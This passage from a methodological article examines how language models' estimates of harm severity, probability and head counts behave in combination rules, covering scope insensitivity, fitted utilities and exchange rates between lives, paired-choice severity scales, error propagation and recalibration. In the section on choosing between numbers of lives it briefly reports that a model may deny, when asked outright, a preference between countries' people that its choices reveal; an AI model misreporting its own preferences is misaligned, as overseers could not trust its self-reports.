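| 0.98 | Highest, rated together | × 1.97 | × 55 |
| 1 | Exact proportion, for comparison | × 2 | × 60 |

With an exponent of 0.2, the sum must grow 32-fold for the rating to double. A standard estimate of the exponent for people is 0.88, but it comes from their choices between gambles rather than from ratings of feelings.

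Rating all the sums in one prompt also changes the answer from a single number to a list, which could by itself spread the ratings out. Marks and Vollberg therefore also had the two models rate one sum at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The exponents were 0.34 to 0.56, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the same models without that history, so comparison does seem to straighten the curve. But some runs in this condition gave nearly straight lines and others nearly a single step, so the average exponent describes few of them well. A second experiment, with percentage changes in a share price, produced the same order, with exponents of 0.26 to 0.43 when each change was rated alone, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier ratings were in view and 0.98 to 0.99 when all the changes were rated together.

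Ratings that rise in a straight line with the sums aren't proof of better judgment, because a model given all the sums in one list can simply space its ratings in proportion to them. Each rating then depends on the rest of the list. A proportional rating for winning £12 is 50 if the list ends at £12, but 0.6 if it ends at £1,000. The limits of the scale can also flatten the curve. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 almost the highest possible rating, which left little room for a stronger reaction to a larger win.

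The models were rating their own supposed feelings about small sums, not estimating harm to other people, and Marks and Vollberg don't claim that the models feel anything. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they rated each sum alone. A designer could check whether the same is true of benefits and harms. If it were, a rule like SafetyAnalyst's, which subtracts one from the other, would lean towards approving requests.

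### How people respond to more victims

People's judgments don't grow in proportion to numbers either, so proportional ratings would not necessarily agree with theirs. Rottman and Young (2019) note that people usually judge larger wrongs more harshly, and condemn a serial killer more than someone who killed once. But in some contexts, people's moral judgments respond strikingly little to how large or frequent a wrong is. Economists and psychologists call a weak response to numbers *scope insensitivity*.

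The effect may be strongest for disasters. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) reviews research on *psychic numbing*, the weakening of empathy as the number of victims grows, and reports that empathy barely differs between one very large death toll and another. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that emotional language on Twitter declined as daily cases and deaths rose. That fits psychic numbing, but people may also have grown used to the news. Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* (2011) discusses the psychologist Loran Nordgren's finding that a criminal who harms more people can receive a milder punishment.

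Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, looked for the causes of this effect, a widely reported tendency to spend more on saving identified people than on saving an equal number of statistical ones. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* describes an experiment in which people who saw both a victim's story and statistics donated less than people who saw only the story, and almost as little as people who saw only the statistics. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, reports an identifiable victim effect in language models too, and finds that alignment training and reasoning amplify it. A researcher can test for this in a hybrid model by giving one of the injured residents a name and a family, which should change neither the number of people injured nor the estimated severity of each injury.

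A forecast of how the public will judge the plant's owners should include this numbing, but an adviser to the owners needs a figure that counts the three-hundredth injured person as much as the first. In four experiments with 1,617 people, Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, found that the same difference in magnitude changed people's praise for good acts more than their blame for bad ones, so a curve fitted to judgments of good acts may not fit judgments of harmful ones.

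### Choosing between numbers of lives

Language models have answered many questions about lives in the form of choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They swapped the order of the options, pooled the answers and fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often. Their formula for the probability of choosing x over y is

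P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ describes how much that utility varies between askings, and Φ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

For outcomes that differ only in the number of people saved, Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits very well:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

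On this curve, every doubling of N adds the same utility, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives one model's fitted utilities as +2.27 for saving 2 humans and +2.91 for saving 60. A logarithmic curve through those two points has a slope *a* of 0.19. The model did respond to numbers. When it compared people from different countries, its three highest utilities were all for saving 60 people and its three lowest were all for saving one. The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, so the figures don't mean that the model valued 60 lives only 28% more than 2. Adding 10 to every utility would leave all the choices unchanged but shrink that percentage to about 5%.

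Mazeika and colleagues also used the curves to calculate *exchange rates* between lives. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When two groups have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is

rate = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

so it depends on the response to numbers as well as on the preference between groups. Suppose the gap b₁ − b₂ is 0.46 and the square root in the choice formula equals 1. The model then picks one life from the first group over one from the second 68% of the time, which is a mild preference. With *a* = 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 lives for one. With *a* = 0.4 it is 3.2, and with *a* = 0.2 it is 10. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between groups combined with a weak response to numbers.

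The question can also be read another way, because the model is asked which state of the world it would prefer without being told that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more surprising or more welcome one. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. Anyone designing a rule that depends on the relative value of two groups of lives should either get that value from a question that states who lives and who dies in each case, or set all lives equal.

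*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fitted utilities stay the same when the task changes. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, sometimes with no context and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts (average rank correlation 0.96), but rankings within a category changed more. In the human lives category, which covered deaths prevented and years of life added in seven regions, the rank correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B.

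To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. For comparisons of lives with $1 million or $100 million, the figure was about 1.9. The highest values may be unreliable, because a ratio can change greatly when its denominator is close to zero. These are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, so they aren't directly comparable with the ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o. Each outcome about human life concerned a single death or a single year of life, so the experiment shows how the weight on one life varies, but not how models respond to larger numbers of lives.

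Models can also respond too strongly to harm. In one of Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios, a platform considers banning a controversial user to prevent harm. When the text spelled out severe consequences, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" was enough to reverse the preferences of models in the GPT-4 and Claude series. These are again final verdicts, so they don't show whether the models overestimated the harm.

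### Testing scope without a true value

Economists use the *scope test* to judge people's answers about the value of things nobody sells, such as a clean river. The test checks that people value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller good it contains. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied it to six language models using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Alexander and Kling chose the role of adviser because a person who would pay less for a larger good may just have odd preferences, while an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

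Alexander and Kling tested scope in two ways. The first test compared cleaning up every area to a given standard with cleaning up every area to a higher standard, which delivers everything the lower standard does and more. The models failed this test only once, and that failure could be due to chance. The second test compared the household's local watershed with a region about 25 times as large that included it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 valued the local clean-up at $1,620 a year and the regional one at $919.

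The table shows estimates of the yearly tax that a household earning $75,000 should accept, first for the local watershed and then for the region, beside the average answers of the people surveyed. Passing requires only that the estimate for the region is not lower than the one for the local watershed.

| Clean-up | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $316 → $300 | $1,155 → $1,463 | $1,623 → $2,066 |
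| Every area reaches the higher standard | $492 → $463 | $1,808 → $1,753 | $3,156 → $3,156* |
| Every area reaches the lower standard | $217 → $207 | $1,220 → $1,058 | $1,184 → $1,747 |

\* Above the highest tax in the survey, so imprecise.

Making the area 25 times as large raised the models' values by at most 48%. Sonnet 5's values fell slightly in two rows, though by no more than chance could explain, and it passed on the main measure, the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. People's values barely changed either. That may be reasonable, because a family can care mostly about the river near its home. This reason doesn't apply to estimates of the total harm from a leak, because 25 times as many injured residents means 25 times as many injuries. Alexander and Kling also point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with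 a discount for distance.

### Ratings, amounts and comparisons

The form of the question can matter as much as the size of the harm. Each common format leaves something out.

| Format | Example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rating | How bad is this, from 0 to 100? | What kind of harm would score 100 |
| Magnitude estimate | If a broken arm counts as 10, how bad is this? | Whether the proportions hold far from the benchmark |
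| Open-ended amount | What is the most a household should pay to prevent this? | How far the figure reflects income and wording |
| Yes-or-no vote | Should the household pay $500 to prevent this? | Whether the respondent tends to say yes |
| Paired choice | Which of these two is worse? | How much worse it is |

Bounded ratings are the most familiar response scale, and they can give absurd results. In nine experiments with people, *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) showed that ratings on a labelled scale can make a humiliating prank look at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. Chituc (2025), one of the researchers, used everyday adjectives to explain why. Someone who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house. In the same way, a person who rates only the prank compares it with other pranks, so "extremely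 immoral" means extremely immoral for a prank.

The absurd results disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation, in which everyone judges an act against the same explicit benchmark. According to Chituc, people's ordinary ratings of the two acts differed only when they saw both, while their magnitude estimates differed whether they saw the acts together or separately. The researchers also used magnitude estimation to revisit a recent study of moral luck (the effect of chance outcomes on blame) and reached essentially the opposite conclusion.

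This is a plausible explanation for the flat curves that Marks and Vollberg found. A model that is shown only a £2 loss must supply its own reference point for a very unhappy outcome, and it may use a different one for £12. Hybrid models that assess each harm in a fresh chat have the same problem. SafetyAnalyst defines its severity labels in words, which gives the language model some fixed points, but its highest label has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 100 people and one that kills 100,000 can both be "major".

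The experiments on pranks and war crimes tested people, so we don't yet know whether a benchmark would make a language model's ratings more consistent. A designer could test this by changing the benchmark. If a model rates a death at 5,000 when a broken arm is set at 10, it should rate a broken arm at 2 when a death is set at 1,000. If it doesn't, at least one of the ratings is not on a true ratio scale.

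Different formats can also produce contradictory answers, as Alexander and Kling found with the two smallest models in their test. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first votes, even when a household earning $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year. But when asked for the most that a richer household, earning $100,000, should pay, it gave median answers of $575 to $1,650. GPT-4o-mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000, but its median maximums were between $400 and $1,200. A general tendency to answer yes could explain the votes, and Alexander and Kling plan to check this by swapping the order of the options. The open-ended amounts also depended on whether the model reasoned before naming a figure, which multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

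Showing the harms side by side solves the problem of changing reference points, but it introduces an order effect. In seven experiments with 6,075 US adults, *Reluctance to Downplay* found that people who judged a milder act first readily condemned a worse one more strongly, while people who judged the worse act first often condemned both equally. If language models show the same pattern, their ratings will be closer together when a list begins with the worst harm than when it begins with the mildest. Averaging the ratings over several shuffled orders would be an easy precaution.

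### Severity scales from paired choices

Paired choices avoid the question of what 100 means, and a researcher can turn enough of them into a scale. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this for harm severity with one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked it which of two harms was more severe, read off the probability it assigned to each answer and averaged over variants of the prompt. They then fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each harm j a severity v such that

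P(harm j is worse than harm k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vⱼ − vₖ)))

If two harms have the same severity, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The resulting order matched the direction of the model's choice for 98% of pairs of harms, and most of the exceptions were pairs that the model found hard to separate. The order was broadly as expected, from short delays and routine disruptions up to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths. Such a wide range makes consistency easier, since few respondents would hesitate between a delay and 100 deaths. The result also comes from one model and measures its agreement with itself, not with people, but it shows that a language model can order a varied set of harms with very few contradictions.

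A consistent order doesn't determine how far apart the harms are. Suppose a model rates a broken leg as worse than a bruise 99% of the time, and a death as worse than a broken leg 99% of the time. Both gaps are then ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, because the formula depends only on those percentages. This puts the broken leg exactly halfway between the bruise and the death, which few people would accept as a measure of harm.

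The table shows two sets of severities that give the same order.

| Harm | Fitted to the choices | Another scale with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 0 | 1 |
| Broken leg | 4.6 | 50 |
| Death | 9.2 | 100,000 |

If a rule multiplies severity by the number of people harmed, three broken legs are worse than one death on the fitted scale, but one death is worse than 1,000 broken legs on the other scale. Asking which harm is worse cannot settle which scale to use, however many such questions are asked. The zero in the fitted scale is also arbitrary. Jaipersaud and Creager set theirs at the average harm, so milder harms have negative severities, and the rule would count them as benefits.

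Distance also affects how easily people compare two items. *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude* asked people to pick the more severe of two moral violations for every pair from a set of 20. They decided faster when the two violations were further apart in severity, which is called a *distance effect*. Response times, like a model's choice probabilities, therefore contain some information about distance. But they measure how easily someone can tell two wrongs apart, and a death is so obviously worse than a broken leg that the response time barely reflects how much worse it is.

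Questions about trade-offs can show how far apart two harms are in severity. A researcher could ask how many broken legs would be as bad as one death, or what risk of death would be as bad as breaking a leg for certain. If the answer to the second question is one in a thousand, and "no injury" counts as zero, a death is 1,000 times as bad as a broken leg under a rule based on expected harm. She can then check the two answers against each other, although they need not match exactly if she thinks the total harm to many people is not simply the sum of the harm to each.

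In a related check, Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's fitted utility for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two should be equal if distances on the utility scale are meaningful, and they were closer in more capable models. This suggests the distances are not arbitrary for those models. But the test covered a mixed set of outcomes, and they reported the average error across all of them, so large errors on a few severe harms could go unnoticed.

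## How errors pass through the combination rule

A repair estimate that is 20% too high can reverse one verdict and leave another almost unchanged. The effect depends on the form of the combination rule and on how close the case is to the rule's dividing line. For the rules described so far, we can calculate how far a given error moves the result with a little algebra.

### Repair costs in Hank's rule

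Hank's rule is simplest when written in log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ(offer − β·comp)

If the language model overestimates the repair cost by δ dollars, the log-odds fall by γβδ, whatever the offer. The effect on the probability depends on where p started. For a small error,

change in p ≈ −γβδ · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so the same error changes p about a fifth as much at 0.95 as at 0.5. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.001 per dollar, and the model estimates the cost of a $3,000 repair at $3,500. Predicted acceptance then falls from 50% to 38% for a $3,000 offer, and from 95% to 92% for a $6,000 offer.

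The approximation breaks down for large errors. If the model's estimate for the same repair is $6,000, the formula gives a fall in acceptance of 75 percentage points from 50%, which is impossible. The rule itself gives an acceptance of 5%.

Errors in price estimates are often closer to a fixed percentage than to a fixed sum, so this rule is much more sensitive to errors about expensive damage. A 20% error on a $500 fence is $100 and shifts the log-odds by 0.1, while a 20% error on a $300,000 house is $60,000 and shifts them by 60. The regression in the original Hank study used the logarithm of the compensation, and in a rule like that a 20% error shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every price.

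Random errors in the repair cost don't cancel under a curved rule. Suppose the offer is $6,000, the repair costs $3,000, and two runs of the model estimate the cost at $1,000 and $5,000. The average estimate is correct, and applying the rule to it gives a p of 95%. But if a researcher applies the rule to each run and then averages the results, she gets 86%, because the high estimate lowers p far more than the low one raises it. If she wants the prediction for the average cost, she should average the estimates first.

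In the fishing story, an error may have no effect unless it moves the estimate across a threshold. If twenty people want the new hook and GPT-4 estimates ten, the fish die out either way and the prediction stays at 44% acceptance. If eight people want it and GPT-4 estimates two, the prediction rises from 44% to 76%.

### Adding up hundreds of effects

SafetyAnalyst's score is a sum, with roughly 490 harmful effects for each harmful request when Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the tree. Suppose that the error in each effect's contribution has a standard deviation of σ, and that any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the total of N effects then has a standard deviation of

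σ · √(N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

Independent errors partly cancel, so with 490 effects the total error is only about 22σ. If all the effects share the same error, nothing cancels and the total error is 490σ. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors gives 156σ, seven times the figure for independent errors. A long list therefore protects against error much less than it seems to if the language model tends to overrate everything in an alarming request.

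SafetyAnalyst subtracts benefits from harms, so some errors shared by both cancel. If a model overestimates every likelihood, the totals for harms and benefits both rise, so the score rises by less than the harm total does. But Li and colleagues found that harms dominated the score, so much of a shared error usually remains.

The effect of a wrong label on the score depends on the weights. In SafetyAnalyst, the fitted weight for low-likelihood effects was near zero, and minor harms added almost nothing to the score. Labeling a significant harm "minor" therefore removes nearly all of its effect on the score, though labeling it "major" changes nothing. A catastrophe with a 25% chance of happening also adds almost nothing, because 25% counts as "low".

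### Multiplying probability, severity and number

Multiplying estimates also multiplies the factors by which they are wrong. If the estimates of probability, severity and number of people are each double the true value, the estimate of expected harm is eight times the true value. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log error of the product is the sum of the three log errors.

Suppose the log errors, in natural logarithms, have standard deviations of 0.5 for probability and 0.7 each for severity and number. A typical probability estimate is then wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and the other two by a factor of 2. If every pair of log errors has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation s of the total is given by

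s² = 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.7² + 2ρ(0.5·0.7 + 0.5·0.7 + 0.7·0.7) = 1.23 + 2.38ρ

The last column of the table assumes that the log errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between each pair | s | Typical error factor | Factor that covers 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 4.7 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 6.7 | 41 |

For the earlier example with an expected harm of 50, typical estimates run from about 16 to 150 if the errors are independent and from about 11 to 240 if their correlations are 0.5.

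The largest errors dominate the combined error because the formula squares each one. If the errors are independent, a perfect probability estimate would reduce the typical error factor from 3.0 to 2.7, and a perfect severity estimate would reduce it to 2.4. A designer with time to improve only one input should choose the least certain.

A comparison between two options can be much more reliable than the estimate for either one. If the owners of the chemical plant are choosing between repairing the siren this week and repairing it next month, the same severity and head count may appear in both products. Any error in them then cancels when the owners divide one product by the other, and only the two probabilities matter. The error affects the result again if they compare expected harm with the cost of the repair in dollars.

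### Why errors in one scenario correlate

A language model usually estimates severity, likelihood and the number of people affected from the same short description. If the description calls a leak "horrific", the model may raise all three estimates together. An ambiguous description has the same effect, because a model that takes "a leak" to mean a ruptured tank will expect both worse injuries and more of them. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2023) warns against ignoring dependencies like these without good reason, because doing so can lead to wrong decisions.

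The best available evidence of such correlation comes from essay marking, where psychologists call it the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five skills. When a model gave all five marks in a single request, a general impression of the essay influenced them all. In a later test of six of the cheaper models, the median correlation between marks, beyond what real differences between essays explained, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each skill had its own request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one request per criterion in its main tests to avoid this effect.

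If errors in estimates of harm were correlated to the same extent, asking for each estimate in a separate request would reduce the typical error factor in the example above from 4.1 to 3.6. This reasoning draws an analogy between essay skills and harms, and the improvement came from an exploratory test. Researchers could test the effect of separate requests directly on hybrid models. When Kwon and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the relevant features, they asked it to rate all the features of a scenario in one request, which could have produced the same kind of halo.

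Separate requests can also produce mismatched estimates. One chat may give the probability of any leak, however small, and another the severity of the worst leak, so multiplying them combines figures for different events. A designer can avoid this by defining the event in every request, for example as "a leak that sends at least one resident to hospital". Related probabilities are another exception, since asking for them together makes them more coherent.

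Correlation between errors can also reduce the combined error. A model that assumes a larger leak should also assign it a lower probability, because large leaks are rarer. If the log error for probability had a correlation of −0.5 with each of the other two, and those two still had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the typical error factor would be 2.7, slightly below the figure for independent errors.

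### Averages of skewed estimates

Errors that multiply are lopsided in ordinary units. If the true expected harm is 50, an estimate three times too high is 150 and one three times too low is 17. The average of the two is 83, although neither direction was favoured. When log errors follow a bell curve,

average = median · exp(s² / 2)

In the earlier example, the average estimate is 1.85 times the median if the errors are independent and 3.4 times the median if they have correlations of 0.5. Suppose a regulator adds up estimates for 100 plants, each with a true expected harm of 50, and the median estimate is correct. The true total is 5,000, but the estimates would add up to about 9,200 with independent errors and 16,800 with correlated ones. A few large overestimates would account for most of the excess.

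Switching to medians doesn't always help, because a model's estimates can be right on average and still have a median that is too low. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, work through this case for diet records. If a model's head counts are right on average and have a log standard deviation of 0.7, their median is 22% too low. Only comparing a model's answers with known values can show whether their average or their median is closer to the truth.

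### Counting insensitivity to numbers twice

Suppose a model's estimate of total harm grows with the number of people N as N^0.3. An exponent of 0.3 is plausible because chat models that rated sums of money one at a time had exponents of up to 0.37. A thousandfold difference in the number of people would then produce about an eightfold difference in the estimate (1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9).

Suppose the combination rule has an exponent of its own. A psychologist who knows that people's judgments respond weakly to numbers might raise the harm to the power of 0.5, so that 1,000 victims count about 32 times as much as one. If she enters the language model's compressed estimate instead of the true number, the exponents multiply to give 0.15, and 1,000 victims count only 2.8 times as much as one. She has then counted human insensitivity twice, once in estimates that already resemble people's reactions and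 once in the exponent meant to describe those reactions.

Double counting can reverse a comparison between risks. Suppose risk A is a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people and risk B is a 10% chance of injuring one person. In the table, each probability is multiplied by the weight the rule gives to the number of people.

| How the number enters | Weight of 1,000 people against one | Risk A | Risk B | Worse risk |
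|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number, no exponent | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | A |
| True number, exponent of 0.5 in the rule | 32 | 0.32 | 0.1 | A |
| Compressed estimate, no exponent in the rule | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 | B |
| Compressed estimate, exponent of 0.5 in the rule | 2.8 | 0.03 | 0.1 | B |

The simplest remedy is to ask the language model for the number of people affected and leave all nonlinear weighting of that number to the combination rule. If the story states the number, a script can check that the model copied it correctly.

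Undoing the compression afterwards is harder. A designer who knows that the exponent is 0.3 can restore the thousandfold difference by raising the estimate to the power of 1/0.3, or 3.33, but this also multiplies the log error by 3.33. An estimate with a log standard deviation of 0.2, or a typical error of about 22%, would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9.

The opposite mistake is to multiply a rating of total harm by the number of people, N. With the same exponent of 0.3, the product grows as N^1.3, so 1,000 people count nearly 8,000 times as much as one.

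### What refitting corrects and what it distorts

A refitted regression can correct a constant shift or stretch in its inputs, which a fixed rule passes on. Suppose people's judgments equal w·x, where x is the true severity, and the model's estimate is a + b·x. Rearranging gives

w·x = (w / b) · estimate − w·a / b

The regression therefore finds a weight of w/b and puts the rest into its constant term. Its predictions are as good as they would be with the true severities. This holds only if the shift *a* and the stretch *b* are the same for every scenario, including new ones.

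Random error is different, because it changes the weight without leaving the predictions intact. With one input and a linear regression, the fitted weight is the true weight multiplied by

λ = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true severities have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, λ is 0.8, so a true weight of 1 is estimated as 0.8. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that in logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the same factor is approximate and is most accurate when the effect or the error is small.

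The smaller weight is right for predicting judgments from equally noisy estimates. But it is a misleading measure of how much people care about severity, and it will be too small if the designer later switches to a more accurate language model without refitting.

Some random errors don't bias the weight. Suppose a model estimates that every housing estate has 400 residents, which is the correct average, but the actual number varies from estate to estate. The errors are the differences between the actual numbers and the average, which statisticians call *Berkson error*. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* notes that Berkson error doesn't bias the slope in a simple linear regression, although predictions for particular estates are still less accurate.

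When a regression has several correlated inputs, random error in those inputs can raise or lower a weight. Suppose people's judgments depend on severity with a weight of 1 and on likelihood with a weight of 0.5. Both quantities have a variance of 1. The language model estimates likelihood perfectly, but its severity estimates have random error with a variance of 1. The table shows the weights that a regression would produce with unlimited data.

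| Correlation between true severity and likelihood | Fitted weight on severity | Fitted weight on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.6, likelihood seems more than twice as important as severity, when the reverse is true. This happens because the likelihood estimate contains information about severity that noise has obscured in the severity estimate, and the regression uses that information. *Random measurement error* found the same range of effects in data on cardiovascular risk, where random error could weaken, exaggerate or leave unchanged an estimated relationship.

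In the first row, likelihood would get a weight of 0.37 even if people ignored it. A psychologist might then wrongly conclude that people consider likelihood as well as severity. In some of the simulations in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016), the rate of such false conclusions approached 100%. Large samples made the problem worse because they make a spurious weight easier to detect. A hybrid model can therefore predict judgments well even when its weights don't reflect what people care about.

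The errors may also depend on the judgment itself. If a language model forms an overall verdict first and then gives severity and likelihood estimates to match, those estimates contain information about the verdict that the true quantities don't. The regression can then exaggerate the estimates' weights. Keogh and White call this *differential error*. A familiar cause in medicine is that people who fall ill remember their past habits differently from those who don't.

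### Recalibrating on a small human sample

The simplest correction is to collect known values or human ratings for some scenarios, measure how far off the model's estimates are, and adjust the rest. For Hank's story, a researcher could get builders' quotes for ten kinds of damage. If the model's prices are typically 40% too high, she can divide all of them by 1.4.

Sunkavalli tested this on the essays, using marks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Before any correction, the models' marks had a typical error of 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error, measured on a small sample of essays that people had marked, gave these results:

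| Human-marked essays | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays achieved most of the improvement, and the rest added little. If a model still disagrees with people by about 159 points after a perfect correction of its average, a correction based on n essays should leave an error of 159·√(1 + 1/n), which is 167, 162 and 160 points for these samples. Using more essays this way can't reduce the error below 159, because the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays. Correcting the spread as well as the average reduced the error to 154 points with 100 essays. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of marks, left an error of 178 points, probably because it followed chance features of the small sample.

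The remaining errors matter most near a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human marks but failed under one harsh model's marks before recalibration. Recalibrating on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the share that the model wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result. A recalibrated rule for flagging harmful requests could also misclassify borderline cases.

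A single correction also assumes that the error is the same across the scale. On two of four sets of English essays, the models graded good essays more harshly than weak ones, so no constant adjustment could have corrected the scores for both groups. If a researcher recalibrates severity estimates using bruises and broken arms, she has little reason to trust the correction for deaths. When estimates are multiplied together, she should measure and correct their errors as factors, because an error of a fixed number of points or people doesn't have a constant effect on the result.

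She also has to repeat the work when the language model changes. In Sunkavalli's study, the largest shift between two versions of a model was 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

### Measurement-error models

Recalibration aims to improve the estimates, whereas a measurement-error model aims to recover the right weights. The most common method is *regression calibration*, which Keogh and White describe for studies of diet and disease. For a hybrid model, it would work as follows:

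1. Collect people's severity ratings for a sample of scenarios.
2. In that sample, fit a regression that predicts people's ratings from all of the language model's estimates, including likelihood.
3. Use this regression to predict the human severity rating for every scenario.
4. Fit the moral judgments to these predictions instead of the original estimates.

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, step 2 gives a predicted severity of 0.39 times the model's severity estimate plus 0.37 times its likelihood estimate. Step 4 then recovers the true weights, 1 on severity and 0.5 on likelihood. Random noise in the human ratings doesn't bias the result, but a small sample makes it imprecise. The method fails if the errors are differential.

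Without human ratings, a researcher might try to estimate the error by asking the model each question twice. That works only if the errors in the two answers are independent. Suppose the true severities have a variance of 3, persistent errors a variance of 1 and random errors a variance of 1. The fitted weight is then 3/5, or 0.6, of the true weight. The repeated answers have a correlation of 4/5, so the researcher divides by 0.8 and gets a corrected weight that is still only 0.75 of the true one. Keogh and White point out that researchers can't detect a constant shift, a stretch or a correlation between errors from repeated measurements. They suggest trying a range of assumed values for the stretch and the correlation to see how much the result changes.

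Some newer methods combine many machine-made labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed one that gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the machine-learning model. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write this kind of correction as

corrected value = model's value + (S / π) · (human value − model's value)

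Here π is the probability that the researcher picks a scenario for human rating, and S is 1 if she picks it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model rates every scenario's severity at 60, people rate it at 52, and π is 0.1. The corrected value is 60 for a scenario without a human rating and 60 + 10·(−8) = −20 for one with a rating. These values are useless for judging any one scenario, but they average 0.9·60 + 0.1·(−20) = 52, which is the human rating.

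The correction removes bias even if the model is bad, provided that every scenario has a known, nonzero chance of being picked. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains this for a related method. But a bad model can make the result less precise. Suppose people's ratings vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 100 human ratings then has a standard error of 2. If the differences between human and model ratings have a standard deviation of 10, adding thousands of model ratings cuts the standard error to about 1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error rises to about 2.5.

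Wang and Li's results show that combining model output with human labels can increase or reduce error. When they used GPT-5.6 Luna to classify hate speech, the simple correction gave a typical error of 5.78 percentage points in the regression weights, versus 5.23 from the human labels alone. A version that first learned from the human labels how to use the model's output reduced the error to 4.81. *PPI++* (2023) addresses the same problem by automatically giving less weight to poor predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts.

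Wang and Li also found that, with the simple correction, keeping the model's probabilities for all the categories instead of only its top choice reduced the error in the regression weights by 3% to 21% across three datasets and three models. For SafetyAnalyst, the equivalent would be to record a 45% chance of "medium" and a 40% chance of "high" instead of the single label "medium".

These methods mostly correct errors in the outcome of a regression, such as whether a comment counts as hate speech. In a hybrid model, the language model supplies the predictors, and correcting the outcome doesn't fix errors in them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages including pspa, which handles errors in both predictors and outcomes, and ipd, which handles only outcomes.

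### Carrying a distribution through the rule

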